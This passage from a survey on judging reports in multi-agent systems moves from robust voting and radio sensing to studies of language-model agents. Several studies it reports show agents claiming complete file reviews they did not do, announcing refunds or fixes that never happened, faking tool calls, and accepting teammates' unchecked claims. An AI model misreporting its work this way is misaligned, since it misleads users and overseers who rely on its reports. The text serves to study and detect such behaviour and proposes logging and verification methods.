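Clean subsets are therefore a majority when each subset has up to five messages, but not when each has six. If the action is a number, such as a speed, the agent takes the median of the proposals. Most proposals come from clean subsets, so the median must lie between the lowest and highest clean proposals, and the agent doesn't need to identify the false messages.

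If the agent has to choose from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. With subsets of five, false messages can affect at most 52,975 votes (118,755 − 65,780). An action with more votes than that has the support of at least one clean subset. If all the clean subsets agree, their 65,780 votes exceed this number. If they split evenly between two actions, neither action exceeds it on clean votes alone, and the liars could decide the vote.

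Small teams have to use very small subsets of messages. In a team of nine radios, each radio receives eight messages. With two false senders, it can use pairs, and 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain no false message. With three false senders, it has to consider one message at a time. The method works only if fewer than half of the received messages are false.

Sun and colleagues tested subset voting using pairs of messages, with nine agents gathering food and with ten distributors managing stock. Some of the attackers had learned to minimize one victim's reward. Under attack, undefended policies did badly, sometimes worse than an agent that ignored all messages. With subset voting, the reward with one or two false senders was close to the reward with none. Subset voting also did better than the alternatives against three false senders, although the guarantee no longer applied. An agent that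 used one random pair without voting still did much better than an undefended one, so part of the benefit comes from training the policy to depend on only a few messages.

The method can lose useful information, and it requires a lot of computation. If only one agent has noticed an obstacle, just 17% of the five-message subsets include its warning, so the warning will probably not affect the vote's outcome. Running the policy on all 118,755 subsets for each decision is slow. A random sample of 1,000 subsets has a clean majority 99.97% of the time, but over 1,000 decisions the chance that at least one sample lacks one is still roughly 30%. If the subsets are pairs, 80% are clean and a sample of 100 is enough, but each proposed action is based on less information.

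| Defence | What it requires | Main cost | Against an attacker that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-process filter (Mitchell and colleagues) | Overlapping views and known relative positions | Many explanations to compare if several agents may lie | Picture accuracy of 64%, against 76% with no liar |
| Detector and reconstructor (Xue and colleagues) | Labelled examples of false messages | Training for each system and kind of attack | Team score falls by 20% to 30% |
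| Subset voting (Sun and colleagues) | A majority of honest messages | Rare information lost, many runs of the policy | The guarantee still applies |

### Newer work on neighbours' reports

These three filters, which date from 2020 to 2022, judge messages without collecting new evidence. In Anand and Pappas's 2026 study of robots surveying a grid, neighbours also judge one another without a central collector, but they can use some of their measurements to check a report.

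Taherpour, Taherpour and Khattab (2025), in *Adaptive Learning for IRS-Assisted Wireless Networks*, apply trimming to radios that sense a channel. Each radio updates its own belief that the channel is busy with every new measurement. It also receives its neighbours' beliefs, discards the F highest and F lowest, and averages the rest. The belief it then shares is

shared belief = min(own belief, trimmed average)

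A radio needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours to do this. With fewer, it shares its own belief. The two groups of four robots show that having enough neighbours doesn't ensure agreement, since each robot there has four and needs only three when F is 1. Taherpour and colleagues also assume a robust network, and their radios keep listening to the channel, so new measurements can end a deadlock.

After up to 25 rounds, a base station trims the radios' beliefs again and gives more weight to those near the average. It then takes the lower of the result and its own belief. In simulations with eight honest and three false radios, the method detected the owner more often than three earlier methods at every false-alarm rate. This is weak evidence that it beats other defences, because most earlier work assumed honest users, according to Taherpour and colleagues.

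Taking the lower belief keeps false reporters from closing an idle channel, but it leaves the channel's owner exposed to interference. If a radio behind a hill has a belief of 0.05 and its neighbours' trimmed average is 0.95, it still shares 0.05. A base station behind the hill would likewise declare the channel idle even if every radio reported that the owner was transmitting. Cooperative sensing is meant to prevent this hidden terminal problem. The simulations gave every radio the same kind of random fading, so they don't test a receiver that is permanently in shadow.

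## Judging what language-model agents say about their own work

A language-model agent repeatedly calls tools to read files, run commands or query databases, and usually finishes with a statement about what it did, such as "all files reviewed", "tests pass" or "refund issued". These statements are reports in the same sense as "busy" and "idle", but there is often no second report to compare them with.

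They differ from the radios' reports in ways that affect which earlier methods still work:

- They are free text. "I reviewed the repository" could mean opening every file or searching for a few keywords, so a checker first has to establish what the agent is claiming.
- Teams often run several copies of one model, and the copies tend to make the same mistakes.
- The motive is unclear. An agent that claims to have read an unopened file may have lost track of its work, or training may have rewarded it for sounding finished.
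- The software that runs the tools can record every call and its output. Nobody can replay what a radio's antenna received, but a program can look up whether an agent opened a file.

Verification is the method that carries over best to language-model agents. Trust scores also work when the agents' reports are checked against the execution record. Copies of the same model share habits, so a supervisor can pool their records, but voting among them loses much of its value. Fines have little effect on an agent with nothing to lose, so the incentive to report accurately has to come from the rewards in training.

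The execution record also lets researchers define a false report without guessing at intent. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses two yes-or-no judgments: whether the record supports that the agent completed the task as required, and whether the final report claims that it did. A report overstates the work when it claims completion that the record doesn't support. An agent that couldn't open a file, used another source and said so has reported faithfully.

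### Claims to have read every file

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of comparison to twelve models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each task has 100 to 519 files to read, which together fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The files contain one to four planted defects.

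A program used the tool logs to list the files each agent had read. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had appeared in a tool's output. A language model then compared the agent's final report with the list.

| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
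| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as runs that read every file. Most of the difference came from unread files. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read, and 2% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find, but their users knew about the gap.

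These counts also show that a claim of completeness is weak evidence. Even if every agent that read all the files said so, only 47% of the claims would be true. Chair and Varshney's rule would give such a claim a weight of at most 0.64, compared with 2.20 for an honest radio's report. An admission of a gap is much more credible, since an agent has little to gain by inventing one. The supervisor should therefore score the two kinds of statement separately, as it would for a radio that lies in only one direction.

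Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps in their reading. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading laborious, so these rates shouldn't be applied to easier work. There may have been some progress since then. Anthropic states in the system card for Mythos 5.1 that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier models.

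They suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish their work. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent that admits it left work unfinished may score lower than one that hides it. They didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed such graders for an earlier model's false claims and began rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the test came after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

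### What delegation changed

Many agents can hand parts of a job to subagents and combine the results. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files read, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
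| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Misleading reviews, out of 600 | 276 | 183 |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reviews by a third, because the agents finished more of the work. Claims of a complete review also became more credible, with at most 81% true instead of 55%. But when a gap remained, agents admitted it in only 6% of cases, down from 19%. This may be because the remaining gaps were smaller and easier to overlook, or because the main agent sees summaries instead of the files. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

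### Successes that the database does not show

An agent can also do all the steps it reports and still leave the task undone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database shows none. Some of these cases may be honest errors by agents that believed a faulty update had worked.

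Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and announced success in 36% of those failures. In a second set of tasks, older coding agents had to record "success" or "fail" in a database. They recorded "success" in 76% of the failures that had a recorded status.

An agent's report that it is done is more likely to be true when agents usually finish the job. The customer-service agents succeeded in most conversations, so up to 93% of their claims of success were true, compared with at most 47% of the claims to have read every file.

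False success was also much rarer where someone else could check the result. It made up 45% of failures in airline service and 47% in retail, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. The theory of audits would predict this, but Advani cautions that a single domain with about 15 false successes is too little evidence to separate the effect of checking from other differences.

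### Why model judges miss them

Many developers ask another language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five different prompts, and gave some of them the full task specification. Advani scored each judge by how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored only 0.64.

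The judges rated conversations that ended with a confident claim of success as more complete than those that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. When they had only a list of the agent's actions, they treated a long list as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked things up. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

Simple classifiers that count words or actions scored 0.83 on the conversations and 0.95 on the coding tasks. Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its cases could find only about a fifth of the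 false successes among them.

The classifiers are useful for choosing which runs to examine, but half of the runs they flagged at that rate were real successes. They also need new labelled examples for each kind of work, since accuracy fell to about 0.69 when Advani moved them between airline and retail conversations. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed their verdict in 20% to 25% of cases, so agents could probably learn to evade the classifiers.

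### Agents that accept one another's claims

When agents work for different people or companies, no participant can see the whole record. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. The tasks ranged from joint legal work to auctions and contract negotiations. The study sorts the failures into 20 types in four categories:

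| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | The lead agent never contacts the agent that holds a document it needs |
| Grounding and consistent records | 5 | A legal memo lists an expert's report as "not provided", although another agent has it |
| Verification | 4 | An agent relies on another's quotations from websites without opening any of the sites |
| Conduct and fidelity | 6 | A specialist reports "Approved and filed", but its lead finds no approval on record |

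Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in any of these runs of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, even though it could reach the web through its command line. The other agents accepted this, and none asked it to try again. The partner in Huang and colleagues' map experiment also accepted false values, but it had no way to check them.

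Agents checked reports only when the task's rules forced them to, for example when a program compared two results and rejected a mismatch. Even when they noticed a contradiction, they often didn't follow up on it. One shopping agent was told an item was out of stock and gave up on the purchase, even though it had seen a warehouse list showing units available.

Agents could fail in ways that the final result did not show. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks, even though the vendor's agent had disclosed information it was supposed to keep private. Shekkizhar and colleagues found most failures through automated tagging and had people verify the important ones, so the study is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur.

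### When a check costs a coin

Agents check one another when a task offers checking as an option. The language-model robots in Anand and Pappas's grid survey, for example, repeated many of their neighbours' measurements. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Yujiao Chen (2026) used a game with this option to measure how much agents trust a teammate.

Four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and one of them must volunteer the combined four-part password for the team to escape. They can see who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to solve another agent's puzzle for itself, or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps any it has left if it escapes.

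Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that made it reliable or made it fail in chosen games. Chen compared the number of checks with the number made by the same model when it had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game: no memory | Checks per game: D always reliable | Share of checks aimed at D: no memory | Share of checks aimed at D: after one early failure |
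|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 26% | 22% |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D, while the two Claude models kept checking the whole team. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after two failures in a row, but 24% when the two failures were further apart.

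Chen interprets the drop in checking as trust in D, but the evidence is uneven. Sonnet made 2.2 checks per game whether D was always reliable or had failed in the first game, so its drop from 5.3 could come largely from experience with the game or with the other two teammates. The samples are also small, with five runs for each model when D was reliable and ten for each pattern of failures.

Constant checking was associated with low payoffs. In the games with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1 and kept an average of 0.9 coins per agent, compared with 2.9. The extra checks cost each agent about 1.2 coins, which explains only part of the 2-coin gap. Flash's agents also survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's, and nearly all the deaths came in rounds when no agent volunteered. The game penalizes delay heavily, so the result applies more to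 urgent work than to tasks where an extra check does no harm.

### Less checking in teams

Adding agents can also reduce checking, because each agent attends to its own part of the job. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams pursued business goals more effectively than single agents but behaved worse by the standards their developers had trained into them. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*.

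In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

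The teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced it to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours appeared in a second task, recommending news articles, but explained less of the gap there.

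Srinivasan and colleagues, who tested only Claude models, found that having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the agents' instructions stressed safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. In Casheekar and Tangirala's reporting game, too, concentrating responsibility on particular witnesses worked better than spreading it evenly.

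### What to log

A supervisor needs a record of every tool call, with its inputs, output, time and the versions of the files it used. The record must include the subagents' calls, which some programs store separately. The software that runs the tools should write the record to a place the agents can't edit. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation organization METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face and found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

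A list of events may not show whether a claim is true. If an agent runs the tests at 14:02 and edits the code at 14:10, the log contains a successful test, but of an older version. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, recommends linking results to the actions they depended on. *LEDGER* (2026) builds these links from recorded sessions, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to the files, actions and checks behind it.

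### What to check, and how often

The supervisor should first turn the agent's free text into claims that a program can check. The agent can fill in a form that lists the files it didn't open, the tests it didn't run and any sources it substituted, and the program can reject a form with blanks. Asking agents to describe the scope of their review is not enough, because 27.5% of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench didn't disclose what was missing even though the prompts included that request. Comparing the form with the log takes almost no compute, so the program can do it after every run.

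The log can't show whether an agent read carefully. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. To catch this, the supervisor can repeat part of the work or occasionally plant a known defect and see whether the agent reports it.

These checks take more effort, so their frequency should depend on the risk. If a check costs c, an undetected false claim does harm L, and a share p of claims are false, checking is worthwhile when

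p · L > c

At the rate of false claims in OverclaimBench, checking a claim is worthwhile if the harm from accepting a false one is more than about twice the cost of the check. At the rate in Advani's customer-service data, the harm would have to be about 14 times the cost.

The supervisor can estimate p by checking randomly chosen claims. If 59 claims in a row turn out to be true, the share of false claims is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 true claims in a row. The count should start again when the model, its instructions or its tools change. Random checks should continue even after a long good record, and the supervisor should decide how many, because models differ so much in how quickly they stop checking.

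### Who should do the checking

The agent can make the first check. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with three small open models, agents reviewed their own records when a detector found signs of an unsupported claim, and this cut overstated reports by 41% on average. The detector uses the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models can't access. After the agent's own check, a program should check the claims that can be verified against the log, and one named person or agent should be responsible for the rest, with authority to stop the work.

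Running more copies of the same model adds little. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 15 open models that estimated unknown quantities. If ρ is the share of the variation in errors that comes from mistakes all copies make on the same question, N copies are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. The typical ρ was 0.906, so nine copies count as 1.09 and thirty as 1.10. Letting the copies debate removed 93% of their disagreement but none of the shared error, which means that agreement after a discussion is no sign of accuracy.

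The same thing happens with stronger models. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had three copies of a model each judge what a teammate knew or intended. A copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time, and all three were wrong at once 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong 0.15% of the time. So when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the less accurate GPT-5.4-mini.

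Having a different model check an agent's work helps only to a limited extent, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared errors more often, and models acting as judges tended to overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company. A checker from another company is therefore preferable, but its errors are still not independent of the agent's.

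In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A model that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right, so a supervisor who can check only a few claims should start with those on which the models disagree.
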